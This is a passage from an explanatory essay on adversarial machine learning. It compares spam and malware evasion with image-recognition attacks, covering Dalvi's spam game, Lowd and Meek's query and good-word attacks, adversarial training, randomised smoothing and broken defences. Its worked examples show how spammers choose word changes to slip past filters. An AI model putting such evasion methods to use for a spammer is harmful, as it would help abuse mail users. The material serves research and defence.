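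This objective could protect a model against unknown attacks as well as known ones, because if the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no change within the budget can fool the model there. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss and moves back inside the budget whenever a step goes outside it. Mądry and colleagues ran this method from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. The protection therefore depends on that conjecture, and experiments are needed to show how well the trained networks resist attacks.

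The objective rests on three assumptions. First, the examples come from a fixed distribution, so the attacker can alter inputs but cannot influence which inputs are drawn. This is reasonable for photographs. Second, each label yᵢ stays the same after the change, which holds if the budget is small enough. Third, every input is attacked, since the maximum applies to every term of the sum. This is deliberately pessimistic, which does no harm if the aim is to find out how sensitive a model is.

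### The spam game of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues started from the payoffs of the two sides. In their game only spam changes. Changing a message from x to x′ costs the spammer W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes, and getting a message through instead of having it blocked is worth V. The spammer looks for x*, the cheapest version that the filter lets through, and sends it if

the filter would block x, and W(x, x*) < V.

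Otherwise the spammer sends x unchanged. Finding x* exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but rounding the filter's weights makes a good approximation quick to compute.

The defender then works backwards. Legitimate mail has not changed, so the defender only has to revise how often spam takes each form:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

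The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. The defender blocks x′ if the ratio of spam to legitimate mail of that form now exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to let spam in. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests, the penalty for losing a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 times that for missing spam. With their other payoffs, these penalties give thresholds of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5 spam messages for each legitimate one.

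Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message costs the spammer either one unit or an infinite amount, but they left the general case open. One obstacle is the number of possible filters. With 4 words that are each present or absent, there are 16 possible messages and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 filters that label them differently. With 10 words, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ filters. They settled for a sequence of moves in which the defender builds a filter without accounting for the spammer, the spammer responds, and the defender adjusts the filter to that response.

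### A worked example

Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of +2.0, "prize" +1.5, "meeting" −1.0 and "report" −0.8, and blocks any message that scores above 2.0. A spammer's draft with "free" and "prize" scores 3.5. Suppose also that each added word carries a penalty of 1 because it clutters the advertisement, and that deleting "free" or "prize" carries a penalty of 3 because it damages the offer. Deleting "free" lowers the score to 1.5 and deleting "prize" lowers it to 2.0, so either deletion gets the message through. Adding both "meeting" and "report" also works, with a score of 1.7, but adding only one of them does not. The spammer's best option is therefore to add both words, for a total penalty of 2.

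Evasion is therefore profitable if V is more than 2. A spammer who earns 5 from a delivered message adds both words and makes a profit of 3, while one who earns 1.50 cannot evade the filter profitably. If V is between 2 and 3, adding words is the only profitable evasion, so a filter that prevents it stops the spammer altogether. If V is above 3, the spammer can still profit by deleting a word.

To work out the defender's response, suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail. A threshold of 2.0 then means the filter blocks a message if spam of that form outnumbers legitimate mail by more than e² ≈ 7.4 to 1. Suppose also that each combination of words in the table has 10 legitimate messages. The scores then determine the number of spam messages for each combination. Every spammer has a V between 2 and 3.

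| Words besides "free" and "prize" | Score | Cheapest disguise | Legitimate messages | Spam before evasion | Spam after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2 | 10 | 331 | 0 |
| "meeting" | 2.5 | 1 | 10 | 122 | 0 |
| "report" | 2.7 | 1 | 10 | 149 | 0 |
| Both | 1.7 | Not needed | 10 | 55 | 657 |

All four kinds of spam now arrive as the same four-word message. Spam of that form outnumbers legitimate mail by 65.7 to 1, so its correct score is ln 65.7 ≈ 4.2 and the filter should block it. If V were between 1 and 2, only the drafts that already contained one innocent word would change. The ratio would be 32.6 to 1, and the filter should still block the message. If V were below 1, no drafts would change, and the old score of 1.7 would be correct.

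The first row also implies that the filter should let through a message with only "free" and "prize". No spammer sends the bare draft any more, so such a message is now legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests, where the spammer's changes reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter blocked. Their test set had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. At the mildest penalty, a standard filter missed 94 spam messages without evasion, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter that worked backwards missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, this filter missed 164 and the standard filter missed 408.

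These figures are a best case. The simulated spammer followed the defender's model exactly, with costs and values that the defender knew, and was still adapting to the old filter. In the example, a spammer who learns of the new rule can send the original draft again. Dalvi and colleagues ran a repeated version of the game and found that the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Innocent words that spammers add become common in spam and stop helping messages pass the filter, so spammers drop them, and a round later the words are useful again.

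The worst-case objective leads to a different change to the same message. An attacker with a budget of 3 who wants the highest loss will delete "free", because that gives a score of 1.5, while adding "meeting" and "report" gives 1.7. A real spammer adds the two words and stops, since passing the filter by a wide margin is no more useful than barely passing. If training succeeded completely, the difference wouldn't matter, because a filter that withstands the worst change also withstands milder ones. If training only partly succeeds, the developer has trained the filter on "prize" while the spammer sends "free prize meeting report".

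Assuming an attacker on every input does more harm. A colleague's note that contains "meeting" scores −1.0. With a budget of 2, the imaginary attacker adds "free" and "prize", which raises the score to 2.5, and the filter blocks the note. Training counts this as an error and reduces the weights on "free" and "prize". The filter becomes worse at catching spam in order to resist something that hardly anyone would do. A simple fix, which Vorobeychik mentions for malware, is to apply the maximum only to malicious examples.

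### When the defender commits first

In a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds. A spam filter is a natural leader because it is already running when the spammer writes. The defender no longer responds to the spammer's last move, and instead chooses θ in the knowledge that the spammer will adapt to it:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over legitimate mail + Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ(θ); θ), yᵢ) over spam.

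Here δᵢ(θ) is the change, possibly none, that most benefits the spammer against that filter. The worst-case objective is the special case in which every input has an attacker, changes within the budget carry no penalty, and the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss.

In the example, each spam message stopped counts as a gain of 1 and each legitimate message blocked counts as a loss of 7.4, to match the filter's threshold. V is again between 2 and 3. The original filter stops no spam, because every spammer evades it, and blocks 30 legitimate messages, for a total of −222. A filter that blocks every message containing both "free" and "prize" stops all 657 spam messages and blocks 40 legitimate ones, for a total of 657 − 296 = 361. Adding innocent words does not help a message get past this second filter, a principle that Fleshman and colleagues built into malware detectors.

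If V is above 3, however, the spammers delete a word and get through anyway, and the defender loses 40 messages without blocking any of their spam. The strict rule is better than letting all of this mail in only if at least 45% of the spam comes from senders whose V is below 3. The defender therefore needs to know something about the spammers' earnings, but a mail server doesn't collect that information.

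Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects to game-theoretic models of classification because they require "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other knows its own. He considers this untenable in security and proposes adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and will do. The 45% figure is a crude example of how a defender might use such a probability. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, kept the assumption of a rational attacker and worked on the computation, using a form of optimisation suited to yes-or-no features such as whether a word is present.

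### Finding the cheapest message by trial

In all of these models the attacker already knows the filter. Lowd and Meek asked how much work it takes to find out. Their spammer has an ideal message xᵃ, one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send trial messages to see what happens to them. The cost of a message x is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The aim is to find the cheapest x that the filter passes, or one close to it, with a number of trials that doesn't explode as the number of features grows.

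For linear filters whose features can take any value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. They estimate each feature's weight from trials, then change only the feature with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it, as far as necessary. The problem is harder when features can only be present or absent, and even determining whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. If all changes cost the same, the spammer can still find a message at no more than twice the minimum cost.

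The method starts from a message that passes the filter and makes it steadily more like the ideal one. With the filter from the example, suppose the spammer starts from a legitimate message containing "meeting" and "report". Putting "free" back gives a score of 0.2, and then putting "prize" back gives 1.7, both of which pass. Taking out either "meeting" or "report" gets the message blocked, so both stay, leaving two changes from the ideal message. The spammer then tries to replace pairs of changes with a single different one, and finds that deleting "free" gets the message through without either added word. This would be optimal if all changes carried equal penalties, but this spammer assigns a penalty of 3 to losing "free", so the result is worse than keeping the two added words. The guarantee of at most twice the minimum total penalty does not extend to unequal penalties.

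Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with about 290,000 features. More than half the time, it found a message within 17% of the minimum cost, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 trial messages against the first filter and 119,000 against the second. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000. The attack could not start in 16.3% of runs on the first filter and 27.6% on the second, because no permitted change to the text altered the filter's decision.

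The theory penalizes changing a word but not sending a trial message, although a spammer who sent 261,000 of them would probably lose many accounts, and the filter may change before the spammer finishes. Lowd and Meek say that domain knowledge can considerably reduce the number of trials, as their separate experiments with "good words" demonstrate. They left retrained filters as an open question.

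### Viruses and undecidability

Malware detection has a theoretical limit with no obvious counterpart in image recognition. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that no procedure can correctly identify every computer virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. If a perfect procedure D existed, a programmer could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". D would be wrong in either case, because the program would infect files if D returned "not a virus" and do nothing if D returned "virus". In a later journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen argued that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

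Evans reaches the same conclusion another way in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Evans takes any program P, adds code at the end that infects a file, and redirects anything P itself writes to temporary copies so that P cannot infect anything. The combined program is a virus if and only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s to be impossible.

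By contrast, people name the objects in photographs all the time, so developers of image recognition systems know that the task is possible, though not that their methods will achieve it. Human perception also defines the correct answer, so no picture that people agree about is beyond every possible recogniser. Cohen's construction has no equivalent for images, because a photograph cannot run the classifier and then change what it depicts depending on the answer. An attacker can search for pictures that a particular model gets wrong, but no theorem guarantees that such pictures exist for every model.

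The practical importance of the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Evans notes that real computers have finite memory, so in theory one could determine whether a program finishes by running it long enough, though this could take an astronomically long time. The theorem also rules out only perfect detection. A company that allows only a short list of approved programs will stop almost every virus, but it will also block a lot of harmless software. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses. He pointed out that any particular virus can be detected, but that no detector is immune to evasion. One of his sample viruses begins with the line 1234567, so a detector can catch it by checking for that line until the virus's author changes it to 123456.

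The theorem also does not cover every detection task. An ordinary email is not a program, and no paradox rules out a perfect spam filter. The obstacle to one is missing information, because a message usually does not state whether its recipient agreed to receive it.

### Guarantees for a model that may abstain

A detector that can decline to classify some inputs avoids some of these limits. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds however much the test inputs differ from the training data, even if the attacker knows the classifier and the learning method.

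This becomes possible when the model can abstain and the learner receives the test inputs, without labels, before deciding where to abstain. The model needs to be able to abstain because some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Seeing the test inputs helps against an attacker who finds one error and repeats it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, but a thousand copies in a region with almost no training data are suspicious.

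The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, the model abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search continues until no such classifier is left. This works because the true rule is one of the classifiers the search could find. If h were wrong about many of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would agree with it on the training data and disagree on those inputs, so the search would not have ended. The model rarely abstains on unaltered inputs because they resemble the training examples, on which it never abstains.

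With n labelled training examples and n test inputs, the errors on the test inputs and the abstentions on ordinary data each stay below

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε* is a rate rather than a perturbation budget, and δ is a small probability of failure rather than a change to an input. The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For intervals on a line d is 2, so with 10,000 examples and δ = 1% the bound is about 7.6%. For a linear filter on 1,000 words d is 1,001, and the bound is about 20% even with a million examples. For a filter as large as the ones Lowd and Meek attacked, the formula gives more than 100% and the guarantee is empty. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some types of classifier, whereas ordinary learning achieves roughly d/n.

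The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the model rejects. This is usually welcome in a detection task, as long as someone can examine the rejected items or discarding them is acceptable. It is a drawback for a service that must decide immediately, though Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a platform can review a day's images afterwards and remove what it missed.

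A stricter condition is that a fixed rule must determine the true label from the input alone, and this rule must belong to the class of classifiers that the developer is training. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of explicit images, which American law defines by the image itself. Spam does not meet the condition because its label depends on consent. What a program does when it runs is fixed, but a simple function of the file's features is unlikely to capture it. If the best available rule has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. For an η of 1%, that limit is around 10%, up to a constant factor. The theorem is therefore more useful for detection tasks whose oracle resembles that of image recognition than for spam or malware detection.

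### One formalism for both kinds

Vorobeychik holds that a single mathematical problem underlies all of this work. Someone wants the model to produce a particular output for an input x, and looks for a change δ to x that achieves this with cost c(δ) ≤ ε. In his view, fields differ mainly in the cost function c.

He supports this with strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Economists and computer scientists developed it to understand incentives, and the people it models need not be malicious. A rejected college applicant who pays for test preparation solves the same problem as a spammer whose draft the filter blocks. Applicants who would get in anyway change nothing, and neither do legitimate senders. Security researchers usually measure the cost of a change with a norm, while researchers on strategic classification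 tend to use max{0, v·δ}, where v lists a unit cost for each feature. If gaining a point on a test costs 30, then gaining 10 points costs 300, and losing points costs nothing. Vorobeychik says they prefer this form because it makes the mathematics easier. He also observes that the two groups hardly use each other's results. A 2021 paper on training classifiers against strategic applicants does not mention adversarial training.

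One objection is that a college applicant wants to be admitted and has no interest in making the college err. Vorobeychik replies that maximum error is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal in security too, and that adversarial training can use altered examples from any source, including a model of how people behave. This is a good answer for the training procedure, but the spam example suggests that the choice of stand-in still matters, since the attacker who maximises loss deletes "free" and the one who minimises cost does not. The example also supports his emphasis on costs. If deleting "free" cost 1 instead of 3, every spammer would delete it, and a filter that discounted innocent words would achieve nothing.

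Vorobeychik thinks strategic classification differs from security. A college with k places ranks its applicants, so whether one applicant's test preparation succeeds depends on what the others do, whereas a spam filter judges each message separately. Colleges might also want a rule under which nobody gains by misrepresenting themselves. Economists can often assume that if any rule achieves an outcome, a rule of this kind does too. Vorobeychik cites a proof that this holds in classification only if misreporting is transitive, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. A fixed budget breaks this condition. With a budget of two words, one spammer can add two words to a message and another can add two more to the result, but neither can add all four.

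Research on "algorithmic recourse" uses the same equation for the opposite purpose. A lender finds the smallest change that would get a rejected applicant accepted and tells the applicant what it is. An email provider that did this for blocked messages would show spammers how to get past its filter. Whether the defender should publish or conceal the answer depends on whether the defender wants people to make the change.

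Putting every remaining difference into the cost function would make the claim that the fields differ mainly in their costs true almost by definition. The function would assign infinite cost to any change by legitimate senders, so that these senders never change anything, and zero cost to switching between two drafts that sell the same product. A developer would still have to find out who attacks and what the attackers need to deliver.

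Some differences between problems can't be represented by c. The label yᵢ is fixed, which suits spam, because a spammer who adds "meeting" is still sending spam. But a student who prepares for a test may learn something and deserve a different decision. The sum also runs over examples collected before the filter was in use. This is a minor flaw for photographs, but spammers write new messages with the current filter in mind, so the set of examples depends on θ. No choice of c can account for these new messages, because c only applies to changes in the old ones.

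## Laboratory experiments on image recognition

Photographs fit the assumptions behind the worst-case objective fairly well, so researchers can run attacks on a computer and count the errors without knowing anything about real attackers.

### Why small changes are enough

A linear score shows how changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer. Take a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high. With three colour values per pixel, it has 3,072 inputs xᵢ, each between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. The score then moves by

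ε × Σ|wᵢ| = ε × m × n,

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. If m is 0.1 and ε is 8/255, the score moves by 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 9.6, although the average input contributes only about 0.003. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, much as in the spam example earlier. A shift of 9.6 turns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "dog" into about 15 to 1 against.

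Random noise of the same size moves the score very little, because about half of the changes raise it and the rest lower it. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.17.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation when others were blaming the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They tested it with an attack that treats a network as if it were linear close to the image. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, changes the image x to

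x + ε × sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits. People can still read such digits, since each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

The success of such a crude method is good evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, though it doesn't rule out other causes. Six years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reported that no explanation had yet been fully accepted.

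The calculation depends on many inputs that can each change slightly without anyone noticing. A spam filter that records only whether each word is present has no such inputs. The spammer could change nothing under an ℓ∞ budget below 1, and could rewrite the whole message under a budget of 1. Spammers can also combine many small effects by adding innocent words, but readers can see every added word.

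### The standard experiment

Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. As is standard in image research, the attacker has white-box access and a budget that is usually 8/255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack.

The search is usually projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient step many times with a smaller step size. A longer search finds more errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% after one large step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound, because a better search might lower it further.

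### Adversarial training, step by step

Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on a mix of ordinary images and images altered by the one-step method. Its error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets such a network learns to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces, and has no resistance to a longer search.

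Their own procedure for CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training photographs and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8 brightness levels.
2. Take seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of 2 levels.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch. When a photograph comes round again the network has changed, so the attack starts afresh.

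Step 2 makes training take several times more computation, since each adjustment needs seven extra gradient calculations. The network also has to be large, because small networks trained against this attack gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn the ordinary task. The large network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

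### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, within a limited distance. Other researchers had introduced the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it:

1. Train a classifier on photographs with random Gaussian noise, so that it learns to see through the noise.
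2. To classify a new photograph, make many noisy copies and classify each of them.
3. Return the class that wins the vote, or abstain if the vote is close.
4. Calculate from the vote how far an attacker could move the photograph without changing the winner.

With only two classes, or when the runner-up could have all the remaining votes, the distance in step 4 is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 99% gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, p = 90% gives 0.64, and p = 50% gives zero.

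The guarantee holds because changing the photograph shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. The formula covers the worst case, a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift.

Cohen and his co-authors used 100 noisy copies of each photograph to guess which class the classifier predicted most often, and 100,000 to estimate how often it predicted that class, with at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. The method classified 49% of photographs correctly with a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. *Provably Robust Deep Learning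 via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised the result at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists an attack on defences with guarantees of this kind. Such an attack is consistent with the mathematics, because an attacker can make a change larger than the radius the guarantee covers.

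### Where the labels come from

Both methods copy a label from the original photograph to its neighbours. Adversarial training does so explicitly in step 3. A smoothing guarantee means only that the model gives the same answer everywhere within the radius, which is useful only if that answer is right throughout.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow treats the budget ε as a way to label altered images. He would like to test classifiers on every possible image, but having people label each one is slow and expensive. If an altered image stays close to a labelled one, the researcher can reuse the existing label. He calls it a common misconception that researchers want to keep changes imperceptible, and recommends making ε as large as possible without changing the image's class. This partly answers the complaint that real attackers don't need invisible changes, since on this view the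 budget was not meant to describe real attackers.

Limiting how much an attacker may change each pixel suits image recognition because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small change to every pixel. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the limit is more than half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do well.

For malware, Goodfellow suggests transformations of code that preserve what the program does. These transformations don't change the label, but they leave no simple limit on how much the file can change, because two programs that behave identically may have almost no bytes in common. The budget in adversarial training and the radius in smoothing therefore have no obvious equivalent.

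### Defences that failed

Many defences looked successful until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them made useful gradients hard to compute but did not make the model's predictions much more stable under small changes to the image. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, while keeping the changes within the limits that the defenders had chosen.

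For example, a defence might round each pixel to a few brightness levels, like the feature squeezing described earlier. Most tiny changes to a pixel don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the rounded image is still close to the original, so the attacker can run the real defence to get the model's output, then compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

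Athalye and his co-authors attacked the seven defences that hid gradients, testing each without any adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. Under attack, accuracy was 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't hide gradients.

After this, researchers began to attack their own defences more seriously. The share of defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate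 different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They also say that some of the ideas may have merit if tested properly.

By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 211 papers on defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They then asked AI agents to break the working defences. The best agent broke 21% of the real ones, while another broke 75% of a simplified set written for teaching. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones would probably do better.

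Researchers in these experiments attack a defence only within the limits that its designers state, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises. A spammer would ignore such limits. If the designers claim resistance to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an attack of another kind may be useful research, but it doesn't count as breaking the defence. The rule is fair because it makes claims precise enough to refute, but it also means that a defence can survive every published attack and still fail against someone who exceeds the stated limits.

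### Scores in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the newest from 2024.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 74% reported in 2024. Five older networks scored between 63.4% and 66.1% in a March 2026 snapshot reproduced in *Auto-ART* (2026). The improvement since 2017 is real, because Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% from that year was measured against a weaker attack. But even the leading network misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, although they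 are tiny photographs with only ten possible labels.

The scores also depend on AutoAttack finding most of the errors, but a fixed set of attacks can miss some. *On Adaptive Attacks* argues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges this with a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. This shows that software can do part of the work of adapting attacks, and that a defence with a good AutoAttack score may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

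### Dropping the budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a defender's model had to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker could submit any picture that human judges agreed clearly showed one or the other, and it did not have to resemble an existing picture. The model could abstain when it was unsure, though not on too many ordinary pictures, and it lost if it made a single confident mistake.

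These rules give the attacker much of the freedom a spammer has to compose the whole input. The organisers could allow this because people can label the pictures quickly and hardly anyone mistakes a bird for a bicycle. They still needed people to check the attackers' pictures, which experiments avoid when they limit how much the attacker can change an image.

Goodfellow questioned whether models should ignore every change within a budget. He searched a standard collection of handwritten digits for the closest pairs of different digits, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in the ℓ2 norm was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. If a model gives the same answer for every change up to an ℓ2 length of 3 and classifies the 4 correctly, it must also call the 9 a 4. A noisy copy of a 4, however, was still a 4 at an ℓ2 distance of 4.8 from its original.

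The ℓ∞ norm does better here. The noisy copy was 0.3 away, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. But with a perturbation budget of 0.38 or more, the regions around those two digits meet, and no model can assign both labels to the same image.

The 2020 paper *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* found that attackers can exploit this excessive invariance. A proven guarantee doesn't help, because it ensures that the model keeps its old answer even when a small change has turned one digit into another. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem on CIFAR-10. They showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90% because the attack had spoiled some of the images.

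Ignoring small changes can be worse in a detection task. A fraudster can make a genuine invoice fraudulent by changing a few digits to replace the account number. A filter trained to ignore small edits would be more likely to let the altered invoice through.

### Reasons other than security

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues gives two reasons to run these experiments even if nobody will attack the system, one of which is to measure worst-case behaviour. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly. If a strong attacker can't make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either.

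There is a good argument for searching for images that a model misclassifies, but a search covers only the region that the researcher chooses. Goodfellow once took an ordinary phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model gave it a single tag, "material". The photograph was far from any test image, so no search limited to small changes to test images would have found it. A developer who worries about fog or odd camera angles would learn more by searching over those conditions.

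The other reason is to compare models with people. Image classifiers match or exceed human accuracy on some collections of photographs, yet tiny changes that people hardly notice can reduce the classifiers' accuracy to chance or below. The models must therefore process pictures differently than people do. However, the guide mentions evidence that people who see an image only briefly are also vulnerable to some adversarial examples. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the guide, also warns against using human perception to define the correct answer, because people fall for optical illusions and he would like machines to be harder to fool.

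Early results suggested that adversarial training could have the more practical benefit of improving accuracy on ordinary images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found that it cut a large network's error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. But most of the strongest later defences lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

Measuring worst-case behaviour and comparing models with people make sense for recognition tasks, which people want done well whether or not anyone interferes. These aims matter less for spam filters, whose users mostly care about stopping the spam that is actually sent.

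### An attacker in every test

In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) distinguish early attacks on security systems from later attacks on any application of machine learning. They add that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have no connection to real attackers.

A laboratory result can show that an attack is possible under stated conditions, but not that anyone would want to carry it out. The 2019 guide acknowledges that real attackers may have little financial motive to confuse self-driving cars. In these tests the researcher attacks every image, so a robust accuracy of 74% doesn't measure how many pictures in somebody's photo library, if any, an attacker has altered.

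## Laboratory experiments on spam and malware detection

Limits on how much an attacker can change an input don't suit spam or malware, because the attacker only has to preserve the payload. This is easy with spam, since a spammer can add a paragraph of ordinary prose to an advertisement and leave the advertisement intact.

### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004 and tested them on other users' messages from the first eight days of that month.

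One filter used naive Bayes, which calculates each word's weight separately. If a word occurs in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its weight is ln(0.1/1) ≈ −2.3, so it makes a message look more legitimate. The other filter used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maximum entropy missed 31% fewer spam messages.

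Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If the average weight is −0.01, for example, the spammer needs 100 words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages sent) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages sent) |
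|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough (0) | No number is enough (0) |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first words that pass a test | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most effective words that testing can find | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random words to spam backfired because spammers had already been doing it, and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. The training data therefore contained traces of an older attack, which a collection of animal photographs would not.

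The figures of 112 and 149 somewhat understate how many words a spammer would need. They come from the best of four word lists for each filter, and a spammer who can't test won't know which list is best. The list that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against maximum entropy.

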